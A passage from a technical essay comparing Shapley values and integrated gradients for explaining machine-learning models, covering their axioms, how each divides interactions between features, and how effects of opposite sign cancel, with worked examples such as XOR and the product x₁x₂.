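In the second background, the interaction is zero, even though the model is still a pure product. Each background input already has the actual value of one feature, so only the other has to change. This happens without conditional averaging. The features' correlation in the background affects the average output, v(∅), which in turn affects all three terms.

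Product models have recently become much easier to explain exactly. In general, exact Shapley values require a number of model outputs that grows exponentially with the number of features. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) reduced the work for products to an amount that grows with the square of the number of features. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, replace the sum over sets with an integral. Suppose that a present feature j multiplies the output by u_j and an absent one multiplies it by 1. If each of the other features is present independently with probability t, its average factor is 1 − t + t·u_j. Averaging over all t between 0 and 1 reproduces the Shapley weights:

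φ_i = (u_i − 1) ∫₀¹ Π (1 − t + t·u_j) dt, with the product over all features j other than i.

For x₁x₂ at (10,2) with the reference (1,1), the formula gives φ₁ = 9 ∫₀¹ (1 + t) dt = 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 and φ₂ = 1 × ∫₀¹ (1 + 9t) dt = 5.5, as in the first table.

The function inside the integral is a polynomial, so a weighted sum of its values at n/2 points, rounded up, gives the integral exactly. Mohammadi and colleagues extend the method to sums of products, which cover decision trees and several kinds of regression. Their extension works with both single references and background averages. They applied it to a survival model that predicts the relative risk of patients with brain tumours from 396,065 features. The exact calculation took about five minutes per patient on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of up to one millionth in each score cut this to 0.36 seconds.

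Exact computation removes sampling and approximation error, but Shapley values still divide each interaction equally among its features. In a product with factors u_j, the interaction term for a set of features is the product of u_j − 1 over its members, so it is nonzero unless one of those factors equals 1. Each of the 396,065 scores can therefore combine shares of an enormous number of interactions. On a log scale, the same survival model is a sum with one term per feature, so it has no interactions.

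### What the axioms justify

Defenders of the Shapley value can cite proofs that it recovers additive models exactly and is the only method that satisfies its axioms.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove the first result for background averages even if the features are correlated, and for conditional averages if the features are independent. Each Shapley value is then the feature's main effect, as in the previous section. They tested the result on an additive model trained on the Folktables Travel data, using a standard program that approximates SHAP values. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the curve the model learned.

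With conditional averages, correlation can prevent the recovery, as it did for x₁ + 3x₂. It can even give a score of zero to a feature that the model uses. For x₁ + x₂, with the same means and variances and a correlation of ρ, Bordt and von Luxburg calculate the score of feature 1 as (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂. With a correlation of 0.8 and the input (0.5, 1.75), the score is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, although feature 1 adds 0.5 to the output.

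Recovery is a useful guarantee, but it does not support dividing interactions equally. In an additive model, a feature contributes the same amount whatever order the features are added in, so any average of its contributions recovers that amount. Banzhaf values also recover it, as do leave-one-out scores, which measure how far the output drops when one feature returns to its reference value. These methods differ only when there are interactions. Enouen and Liu prove a converse for SHAP with conditional averages: the scores are always enough to identify which model in a class produced them only if no model in the class has interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg themselves do not claim that Shapley values suit every function.

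The uniqueness theorem covers interactions, which makes its axioms more important. Dropping any one of them allows other methods. Kumar and colleagues object to additivity because they see no clear meaning in the sum of two games. They quote a textbook by the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

Kumar and colleagues show what additivity does by describing a crude rule that satisfies the other axioms. The rule gives inactive features zero and divides the change in output equally among the rest. For 100x₁ + x₂ at (1,1) with the reference (0,0), it gives both features 50.5, while their Shapley values are 100 and 1. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity is needed to get sensible scores for additive models, but they argue that Shapley values are as uninformative about non-additive models as the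 crude rule is about linear ones.

This is true of a model with a single joint term. For x₁x₂ with the reference (0,0), both methods give 10 and 10. But most models mix main effects with interactions, and for them the comparison is too harsh on Shapley values. With the reference (1,1), the crude rule gives each feature 9.5 despite their very different main effects, while the Shapley values of 13.5 and 5.5 partly reflect those effects. As the proof above shows, additivity lets each term be divided separately, and symmetry then makes the shares of a joint term equal. Someone who dislikes the equal split of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ therefore has reason to question symmetry, or the use of only the four corner inputs, but not additivity, which plays no part in dividing a single term.

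Some more refined rules also lack additivity. One that game theorists have studied divides each term in proportion to its members' main effects. For the product with the reference (1,1), it splits the interaction of 9 into 8.1 and 0.9, which gives scores of 17.1 and 1.9. This may seem fairer to feature 1, but the rule can't divide the interaction with the reference (0,0), because both main effects are zero.

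Additivity has a clearer meaning than Kumar and colleagues suggest. Hart points out that the sum can be read as an average. If one of two games will be played, each with probability one half, a player's value is the average of that player's values in the two games. Such averages are common in machine learning. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so by additivity its Shapley values are the averages of the trees' Shapley values.

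The Shapley value can also be proved unique without assuming additivity. Hart describes a theorem that Peyton Young published in 1985, which keeps completeness and symmetry but replaces the other two axioms with one condition. If a feature makes the same contributions to every set of other features in two models, it must receive the same score in both. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions, and additivity follows from them. The crude rule violates Young's condition, because feature 2 always contributes 1 in both x₂ and 100x₁ + x₂ but scores 1 in the first and 50.5 in the second. The proportional rule violates it too, because a feature's share of an interaction depends on the other features' main effects.

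Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, gives another answer to the complaint about adding unrelated games by showing that the axioms need to hold only for the game in question, its subgames, and the sums and differences of these. For a model, a subgame is the same model with some features held at their reference values.

Hart also describes a derivation by himself and Andreu Mas-Colell that uses a single equation. It assigns one number, the potential, to the model and to each of its subgames. A feature's score is the drop in the potential when that feature is removed, and the scores must sum to the whole change in output. In the two-feature example at the start of this section, the potential is 1 for feature 1 alone and 2 for feature 2 alone. If p is the potential for both together, then (p − 2) + (p − 1) = 5, so p = 4. The scores are 4 − 2 = 2 and 4 − 1 = 3, which are the Shapley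 values. The drops in the output itself would be 3 and 4, which sum to 7, not the required 5.

Rejecting additivity does little to undermine the Shapley value, because much milder assumptions lead to the same scores. But all these derivations assume completeness, which requires the individual features to receive the whole joint effect. They identify one consistent way to divide that effect, but they don't show that users can answer their own questions with the resulting shares.

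Kumar and colleagues illustrate this second criticism with beetles whose wings grow longer if they have either of two mutations, but only at certain temperatures. When a beetle has both mutations, people tend to explain its long wings by the temperature, because the temperature is necessary, whereas the beetle could lose either mutation and still have long wings. Kumar and colleagues consider this tendency at odds with splitting the outcome among the three causes.

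Let the output be 1 for long wings, and let the reference be a beetle with neither mutation at the wrong temperature. The temperature has an interaction term of 1 with each mutation, and the term for all three is −1, because the two mutations together add nothing to what either one does. Under the equal-division rule, the temperature scores 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each mutation scores 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The temperature ranks first, as people would expect, but neither score equals the effect of changing that feature alone. Changing the temperature lowers the output by 1, and removing one mutation changes nothing. In a beetle with only one mutation, the temperature is just as necessary, but its score falls to 1/2.

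## How integrated gradients divides an interaction

Integrated gradients can divide the same interaction differently from Shapley values with a single reference, because it also uses inputs between the reference and the actual input.

Integrated gradients starts from the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the output changes with feature i when the other features stay fixed. In a linear model, the derivative is the feature's coefficient, and multiplying it by x_i − x′_i gives the feature's contribution. In other models, the derivative varies from input to input, and its value at x can be misleading. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. If the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate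 from 1 to 1.5, spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 instead of 86.

The derivative can also miss an effect completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the reference x′ = 0.

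Integrated gradients avoids both problems by averaging the derivative along the straight line from the reference to the input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The model receives the reference at t = 0 and the actual input at t = 1. In between, every feature has moved the same fraction t of the way from its reference value to its actual value. The formula comes from economics, where people use it to share the cost of a joint project. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published it in 1974.

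The small changes in output along the line add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the scores satisfy completeness. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), completeness holds if f has continuous derivatives everywhere, or if its slope is bounded and its derivatives exist at almost every point of each such line. Decision trees meet neither condition because their output jumps, so integrated gradients does not work for them.

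Integrated gradients takes little computation for neural networks. A program approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that gradients at 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. Exact Shapley values, by contrast, generally require computation that grows exponentially with the number of features.

### The exponent rule

For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1,1) with the reference (0,0), the calculation has four steps:

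1. The point on the line at t is (t,t).
2. The derivative of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals t at that point.
3. The score of feature 1 is (1 − 0) ∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2.
4. The same steps with the labels swapped give feature 2 a score of 1/2.

A change in x₁ has no effect at the start of the line, where x₂ is 0, and has its full effect at the end, where x₂ is 1. The score of 1/2 is the average effect along the line. Averaging can also hide effects of opposite sign, which cancel to zero for XOR.

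The same method works for any product of powers, f = x₁^m₁ × … × x_n^m_n, with a reference of zero. Let M be the sum of the exponents.

1. The point on the line at t is tx, where every feature is t times its actual value.
2. The derivative of f with respect to x_i is m_i f/x_i. At the point tx, this equals t^(M−1) × m_i f(x)/x_i.
3. Multiplying by x_i − 0 leaves m_i f(x) t^(M−1).
4. The integral of t^(M−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/M, so IG_i = (m_i/M) f(x).

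When the reference is zero, integrated gradients gives each feature in a product of powers a share equal to its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. In x₁²x₂, feature 1 gets 2/3 of the output and feature 2 gets 1/3. In x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the shares are 100/101 and 1/101, while Shapley values give each feature half. For a reference x′ other than zero, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the same rule for products of powers of x_i − x′_i.

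The sizes of the input values do not affect the shares. The function x₁²x₂ outputs 10 at (10, 0.1) and 0.1 at (0.1, 10), but feature 1 gets two thirds of the output in both cases. So the exponent rule, like equal division, does not show which feature is far from its reference value.

The rule can be understood by writing x₁²x₂ as x₁ × x₁ × x₂. The three factors grow from zero at the same relative pace, so each gets a third of the output. Two of the factors are feature 1, so it gets two thirds.

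The rule also follows from the Shapley value if the features change in small steps. Sundararajan and Najmi describe dividing each feature's change into m equal steps, treating every step as a separate player, and averaging over all orders of the steps. For x₁²x₂ at (1,1), the steps of feature 1 receive a total of 2/3 − 1/(6m). This total is 1/2 for m = 1, which is the ordinary Shapley value, about 0.58 for m = 2, and 0.65 for m = 10. As m grows, it approaches 2/3, the score from integrated gradients.

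Most models mix main effects with interactions. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5,1), with (0,0) as the reference. Expanding the cube shows where each method's scores come from.

| Part of the output | Value | IG for feature 1 | IG for feature 2 | Shapley for feature 1 | Shapley for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁³ | 125 | 125 | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| 3x₁²x₂ | 75 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
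| 3x₁x₂² | 15 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| x₂³ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 216 | 180 | 36 | 170 | 46 |

The interaction term is 75 + 15 = 90. Integrated gradients divides it into 55 and 35, and Shapley values divide it into 45 and 45. Under integrated gradients, the two features' total attributions have the ratio 5:1, the same as their inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi find this slightly more principled, because the model depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂. The argument is convincing if both features count the same thing. If two people invest 5 dollars and 1 dollar in a fund, each dollar should earn the same return. Few machine learning models add up features in this way. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that requiring attributions to be proportional to inputs in such cases looks more natural for sharing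 costs than for explaining models.

### When integrated gradients and Shapley values agree

If all the exponents in a product are 1, the exponent rule gives each feature an equal share. The two methods then agree for any input and reference, not just a reference of zero. More generally, they agree for every multilinear function, one that is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed, such as 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₁x₃.

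A theorem by the game theorist Guillermo Owen explains why. Suppose each feature is present independently with its own probability, so that the average of v(S) is a function of these probabilities. Owen proved that the Shapley value of feature i is the integral of this function's derivative with respect to that feature's probability, as all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the theorem to compute Shapley values. In a multilinear model, moving every feature a fraction t of the way to its actual value gives the same output as the average when each feature is present with probability t, so both methods integrate the same function. For the firm's spending, both give 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, for a total of 86.

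Adding functions of a single feature, such as x₁³, preserves the agreement, because both methods attribute each function's change to its own feature. Sun and Sundararajan also prove that, conversely, if the two methods agree for every input and reference, the model must be a multilinear function plus functions of one feature each. For other models, the methods can still agree at particular inputs and references. For x₁²x₂² with the reference (0,0), both split the output equally. With the reference (1,0) and the input (2,1), however, the Shapley values are 1.5 and 2.5, while integrated gradients gives about 1.17 and 2.83.

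For x₁x₂², Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, derive both scores for any reference. Subtracting their formulas gives

φ₁ − IG₁ = (x₁ − x′₁)(x₂ − x′₂)²/6.

The gap is zero if either feature keeps its reference value, and it grows eightfold if both features' changes from their reference values double. The methods therefore differ little when the input is close to the reference.

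Feng and colleagues also measured the gap between integrated gradients and Shapley values in neural networks. They trained networks on 10,000 data points simulated from a function of eight features, which included the terms x₁x₂, 0.5x₃x₄², 2max(x₅, x₆) and 1.5|x₇ + x₈|. They then computed both scores for 100 inputs. For x₁, the original function has no gap, but the trained network had a small one. For the other features they examined, the gaps were not much larger in the network than in the original function. They concluded that one could choose between the methods by convenience, and they recommended Shapley values because these also work for decision trees. However, their function has only mild interactions, whereas for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ the two methods disagree about almost half of the output.

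### How the path divides the interaction

We assume that f has two features and that both increase from the reference to the input. If we plot x₁ horizontally and x₂ vertically, the four inputs that Shapley values use are the corners of a rectangle. At each point inside it, the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ measures how fast the slope in one feature changes as the other increases. Its integral over the rectangle is the interaction term a({1,2}).

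Integrated gradients follows the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. It is a path method, which is Sundararajan and colleagues' term for any method that integrates the derivatives along a single path. The scores satisfy completeness for every path from the reference to the input. Sun and Sundararajan show that a feature's scores from two paths differ by the integral of the mixed derivative over the area between the paths. So a path method adds the part of the interaction below its path to feature 1's main effect and the part above it to feature 2's.

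For x₁x₂ from (0,0) to (1,1), the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the diagonal cuts the interaction in half. For x₁²x₂, the mixed derivative is 2x₁, which is larger on the right of the square, so the triangle below the diagonal contains 2/3 of the interaction and the triangle above it contains 1/3. Shapley values always split the interaction equally between the two features, regardless of where in the rectangle it arises.

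Other paths divide the same interaction differently. Moving x₁ first and x₂ second gives x₂ all the credit for x₁x₂, so the scores are (0, 1). Moving x₂ first gives (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over these two orders. If both features move together along the curve x₂ = x₁², the scores are (1/3, 2/3). A suitable path can give either feature any share of the interaction from 0 to 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the simplest path and treats interchangeable features equally, and they argued that no other path has this symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later researchers found a counterexample, a method that follows the straight line whenever two features have the same reference and input values and a different path otherwise. They repair the result by also requiring that scores not change with a feature's units or zero point, for example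 when temperatures are converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among paths along which no feature reverses direction, only the straight line meets both this requirement and symmetry.

### The minimum of two features

For min(x₁, x₂) at (1,3) with the reference (0,0), integrated gradients follows the straight line (t,3t) from the reference to the input. Along this line x₁ is smaller than x₂, so the derivative is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and integrated gradients gives (1,0). The Shapley values are (1/2,1/2), because the output is 0 unless both features are present. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example in the paper that introduced integrated gradients. They call x₁ the critical variable, but consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

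Sundararajan and Najmi return to min(x₁, x₂) at (5,1), where integrated gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. They report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, and interpret them as x₁ raising the minimum and x₂ lowering it. These values are wrong because min(5,0) and min(0,1) are both 0, which makes the Shapley values 1/2 each again.

At (1,3), the scores from integrated gradients correctly predict the effects of small changes. A small increase in x₁ raises the output, while a small change in x₂ has no effect. But resetting x₂ to 0 reduces the output to 0, even though x₂ has a score of 0.

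The scores can also change abruptly between similar inputs. Integrated gradients gives everything to feature 1 at (1,1.01) and everything to feature 2 at (1.01,1), while the Shapley values are 1/2 each at both inputs. This happens because the whole interaction in the rectangle lies on the line x₁ = x₂, where the function has a kink, and a small change in the input moves the path from one side of that line to the other.

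At (1,1), integrated gradients is undefined because the path runs along the kink, where the derivatives do not exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make the same point about the maximum of two features. This matters for neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, because these networks have many kinks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that if almost none of the path lies on kinks, smoothing the kinks less and less gives scores that approach those of the original network. The path to (1,1) does not meet this condition. A symmetrically smoothed minimum gives each feature 1/2 there, however slight the smoothing.

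### The reference changes the shares

The split depends on the reference as well as the path. As in the earlier example, x₁x₂ has no interaction at (1,1) when the reference is (1,0), because only x₂ changes. Integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore both give (0,1), instead of the (1/2,1/2) they give when the reference is (0,0).

In other models, a new reference can also change the exponents that determine the shares. Take x₁²x₂ at (2,1) with the reference (1,0). With u = x₁ − 1, the function becomes x₂ + 2ux₂ + u²x₂, whose terms equal 1, 2 and 1. Integrated gradients gives the first term, a main effect, entirely to feature 2, divides the second equally, and gives 2/3 of the third to feature 1. Feature 1 scores 5/3 out of a total of 4, or 42%, compared with 67% when the reference is (0,0).

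### Are exponent shares more faithful?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the exponent rule is enough to determine integrated gradients completely for analytic functions. These are functions that a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers, can represent around any point. They include neural networks built from smooth functions but not ReLU networks. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method divides every product of powers of x_i − x′_i according to the exponents.
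- It is linear, which extends additivity to weighted sums of models.
- It is continuous, so the scores of longer and longer Taylor approximations approach the scores of the function itself.

The first two conditions determine the scores of every polynomial. The Taylor approximations of an analytic function are polynomials, so the third condition determines the function's scores too. Integrated gradients is therefore the only method that satisfies all three conditions.

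The theorem assumes the exponent rule, so it cannot show that the rule is right. Starting from equal division and linearity gives the Shapley value instead. Other general principles do not settle the choice either. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) describe attribution as dividing up the terms of a Taylor series. They require an interaction between two features to be divided only between those two. The splits (1/2, 1/2) and (100/101, 1/101) both meet this requirement.

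Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the exponent shares more equitable for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, and they are right if the shares are meant to measure each feature's part in a change where both features shrink towards zero at the same relative rate. In such a change, x₁ accounts for 100/101 of the fall in output at every moment, and integrated gradients measures this exactly. Integrated gradients may also use more realistic inputs than Shapley values do. Sundararajan and Najmi note that, with a black reference image, it uses dimmer versions of the actual picture, while Shapley values require images that mix black pixels with actual ones.

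The shares depend on how the model's designer encodes the features. Suppose a model calculates the volume of a room with a square floor from the floor's side length and the room's height. For a side of 4 metres and a height of 3 metres, the volume is 4² × 3 = 48 cubic metres. With a reference of zero for both features, integrated gradients gives 32 to the side length and 16 to the height. If the model takes the floor area (16 square metres) instead of the side length, each feature gets 24, although the room and the prediction are the same. The Shapley values are 24 and 24 in both versions. Sun and Sundararajan cite a proof that Shapley values stay the same under any rescaling of a feature that preserves the order of its values.

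A defender of integrated gradients can reply that the encoding is part of the model, and that a model that squares an input does respond to it more steeply. This is a good reason to use exponent shares when studying how a particular network responds to its inputs, but a weaker one when the user wants to know about the room, since the choice of side or area as the input may be arbitrary.

Sarpong and Commey argue that choosing the correct method of two usually comes down to which axioms one prefers. The choice is easier when the user has a specific question. If the user wants to know what happens when all the features change proportionally, the exponent shares are the right answer. If the user wants to know what happens when one feature is removed from x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, neither method gives the right answer, because setting either feature to zero removes the entire output. A score of 1/101 for x₂ hides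 this more than a score of 1/2 does. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that they had not addressed interactions between features. Later second-order extensions of integrated gradients give pairs of features their own scores.

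## How effects of opposite sign cancel

A feature may raise the output in some settings and lower it in others. These contributions can cancel, leaving the feature with the same score as one that has no effect on the output.

XOR is the simplest case. For inputs of 0 and 1, its formula is

f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

At (1,1) with the reference (0,0), each feature has a main effect of 1, and the interaction term is −2. Each feature's half of the interaction is −1, so both Shapley values are 1 − 1 = 0. In either order, the first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second lowers it back to 0.

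Because the output at (1,1) equals the output at the reference, any method that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable features equally must also give both features 0.

### Cancellation along the path

Integrated gradients also gives both features 0. The derivative of f with respect to x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which equals 1 − 2t at the point (t,t) on the straight line. The first half of the line adds 1/4 to the score and the second half subtracts 1/4:

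IG₁ = ∫₀¹ (1 − 2t) dt = 0.

*Explaining Explanations* (2020) shows this cancellation in a neural network that represents XOR. With a reference of zeros, integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero when both are on, just as it does when both are off. Zero is correct when both are off, because the input is the same as the reference. But when both are on, switching off either feature would change the output from 0 to 1.

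Derivatives can also cancel along a path without an interaction. For f = x₁ − x₁², with x₁ rising from 0 to 1, the derivative along the path is 1 − 2t and the score is 0, just as for x₁ in XOR. Unlike in XOR, resetting x₁ does not change the output. Because the derivatives match at every point, even plotting them along the path would not distinguish the two models.

For integrated gradients, the exact zero for XOR depends on how the model behaves between the four corner inputs. The function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁²x₂ has the same outputs as XOR at all four corners, so its Shapley values at (1,1) are still 0 and 0. Integrated gradients splits the joint term of −2 in proportion to the exponents, giving −4/3 to x₁ and −2/3 to x₂, so the scores are −1/3 and 1/3. These scores show that the model uses both features, but their opposite signs wrongly suggest that the features push the output in opposite directions.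 Resetting either feature to 0 raises the output by 1.

### XOR with two references

The scores change if absent features take values from background data instead of the single reference (0,0). The table gives the Shapley values of features 1 and 2 for each input. The uniform background gives the four possible inputs equal weight.

| Input | Output | Scores with reference (0,0) | Scores with uniform background |
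|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 and 0 | −1/4 and −1/4 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 and 0 | −1/4 and −1/4 |

With the uniform background, the average output is 1/2. Knowing only one feature leaves the average at 1/2, so both main effects are zero. Knowing both moves it to 0 or 1, so the interaction term is −1/2 or 1/2, and each feature gets half of that, −0.25 or 0.25. *Understanding Tree SHAP for Simple Models*, a page in the SHAP software documentation, reports the same scores of −0.25 at (0,0) and (1,1) for a small decision tree trained on 100 rows.

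With this background, x₁ = 1 scores 1/4 if x₂ is 0 and −1/4 if x₂ is 1. Someone who saw only the explanation for (1,0) might conclude that x₁ = 1 favours a high output, and someone who saw only the explanation for (1,1) might conclude the opposite. Each score is correct for its own input but doesn't apply to other inputs with the same value of x₁.

The main effects are zero because opposite effects cancel. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x₂ = 0 and lowers it by 1 when x₂ = 1, and the background contains both cases equally often. A partial dependence plot, which shows the average output for each value of one feature, is therefore flat for XOR. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example of a product, where the plot for one factor is flat if the other factor is independent of it and has a mean of zero.

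Statisticians have long known that an average curve can hide effects that differ between observations. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) therefore proposed drawing a separate curve for each observation. For XOR, half of these curves rise from 0 to 1 and the other half fall from 1 to 0.

### Gender in an admissions model

In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar and colleagues describe an invented admissions model that uses only gender and department:

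f = g + d − 2gd.

Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. The model admits an applicant if f is above zero, which happens only when g and d have opposite signs. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 has f = 0 and is rejected. A man who applied to the same department would have f = 2 and would be admitted.

Kumar and colleagues average absent features over background data in which g and d both have a mean of zero. If g and d are also uncorrelated, the average output is 0. For the rejected applicant, adding gender first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, but adding it after department lowers the output from 1 to 0. Gender and department therefore both score 0, although gender decided the outcome.

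The example depends on explaining the number f instead of the decision. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, and the decision is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection, then the decision is an XOR with a uniform background, and gender never scores zero.

| Applicant (g, d) | f | Decision | Gender's score for f | Gender's score for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | Rejected | 0 | −1/4 |
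| (1, −1) | 2 | Admitted | 2 | 1/4 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | Admitted | 0 | 1/4 |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | Rejected | −2 | −1/4 |

An auditor who explained f for all four kinds of applicant would also notice gender, because two of its scores are not zero. Someone who sees a single explanation is more likely to miss it, because in two of the four rows gender scores 0 for f, even though changing it would reverse the decision.

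### Light and hour in an occupancy model

Kumar and colleagues found a similar near-cancellation in a trained model. They used a public dataset of 20,560 records to train a decision tree with at most three levels, which predicts whether an office is occupied based on the light level and the hour. They then explained 1,000 test cases, using 50 background rows to supply values for absent features. In one of their examples, the light level is 320 and the hour is 10.

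| Predicted probability that the office is occupied | Hour unknown | Hour known to be 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Light unknown | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Light known to be 320 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Change from adding light | +0.16 | −0.24 |

The Shapley value of light is the average of the two changes, (0.16 − 0.24)/2 = −0.04. The hour changes the prediction by 0.01 when light is unknown and by −0.39 when it is known, so it scores −0.19. The two scores sum to −0.23, the difference between the prediction of 0.01 and the average of 0.24. (The paper's text gives the prediction as 0.25, but only the 0.01 in its diagram fits these changes.)

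With the hour fixed at 10, replacing the actual light level with background values raises the predicted probability from 0.01 to 0.25. That change is six times the size of light's score of −0.04, which a user might reasonably read as a sign that light hardly matters here. Unlike the scores for XOR, these scores are not exactly zero, but a report that listed only scores above 0.05 in absolute value would leave light out.

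The same paper gives a less clear-cut example, using a random forest of 10 trees that predicts whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. The Shapley values of sex were mostly close to zero for both men and women, though they varied more among women. Kumar and colleagues also computed the Shapley residual, which measures how far a feature's contribution varies with which other features are present. Nearly all the men had low residuals for sex. Among the women, nearly all the low residuals belonged to those married to a civilian spouse who was not absent, and some of the other women had much higher residuals.

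A near-zero score for sex came with a contribution that was fairly constant for most men but varied for some women. This does not prove that large effects cancelled, because Kumar and colleagues divide each residual by the overall size of the feature's contributions, so a feature with only tiny effects can still have a high residual. The occupancy example is stronger evidence of cancellation because it includes the two opposite changes themselves. Both examples use small models to illustrate how the problem arises, and they do not show how often it occurs in current systems.

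### Zero without symmetry

The features of XOR score zero at (1,1) because they are interchangeable and the total change is zero. Neither condition is necessary for a zero score. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can score zero while it takes part in several interactions with different signs. One example is a gate, a feature that selects which of two other features the model uses.

A four-feature function from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, shows the arithmetic. All features are 0 or 1, and the output follows two rules:

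- If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 when x₂ = 1, or when x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0.
- If x₁ = 0, the output is 1 only when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 1.

The output at the input (0,0,1,1) is 0, and the average output with a uniform background is 3/8, so the scores must sum to −3/8. The table lists every case in which adding x₄ = 1 changes the average output.

| Features already known | Average before adding x₄ | Average after adding x₄ | Contribution of x₄ |
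|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/8 | 1/4 | +1/8 |
| x₂ | 1/8 | 0 | −1/8 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |

The Shapley value gives equal weight to sets of the same size, so x₄'s contributions cancel and its score is exactly 0. The scores of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are −1/8, −1/3 and 1/12.

Yet x₄ matters to this prediction. Together, x₂ = 0 and x₄ = 1 guarantee an output of 0 whatever the other two features are, and neither is enough alone. Changing x₁ and x₄ together flips the output to 1, but changing x₄ alone does not, so a test that changes one feature at a time would also miss x₄'s effect.

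Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. By this definition x₄ is relevant and x₃ is not, but x₃ has the larger score. They prove that for any number of features above a small minimum, some Boolean functions have similarly misleading scores, and they conclude that Shapley values are an inadequate basis for explanations.

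Their conclusion goes too far. Learning that x₃ = 1 raises the average output from 3/8 to 1/2, so a positive score for x₃ is sensible if the question is about averages, though not if it is about guarantees. Their objection is stronger for x₄. They say that a Shapley value of 0 is normally read as "no contribution", but x₄ makes four non-zero contributions that happen to cancel.

### Cancellation across predictions

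Within a single prediction, contributions cancel across feature sets in the XOR, admissions and occupancy examples, and derivatives cancel along a path in integrated gradients. Scores can also cancel across predictions when someone averages each feature's signed scores to get one global number. With the uniform background, each XOR feature scores 1/4 for two inputs and −1/4 for the other two, so its signed average is 0.

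This kind does not require an interaction. In the model f = x₁, inputs with an above-average x₁ get positive scores and those with a below-average x₁ get negative ones. If the inputs that someone explains are also the background data, the signed average of the Shapley values is zero for every feature in every model:

1. With a single reference, the score of feature i at x with reference x′ is a weighted average of the output changes when the feature moves from x′_i to x_i.
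2. Swapping x and x′ reverses each of these changes. It also turns each set of other present features into the set of other absent ones, which has the same Shapley weight.
3. The two scores therefore have the same size and opposite signs.
4. The average over all pairs of inputs contains both versions of every pair, so it is zero.

The result also holds for integrated gradients averaged over the same pairs, because the straight line between two inputs is the same in both directions.

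Global summaries therefore usually average the absolute values of the scores. *φ-Table* (2025) describes ranking features by this average as the common way to report global SHAP explanations, and criticizes it for leaving out the direction of the effects. For XOR with the uniform background, the average absolute score is 1/4 for each feature. These averages correctly show that the model uses both features equally, but they don't show that the effect of each feature depends on the other.

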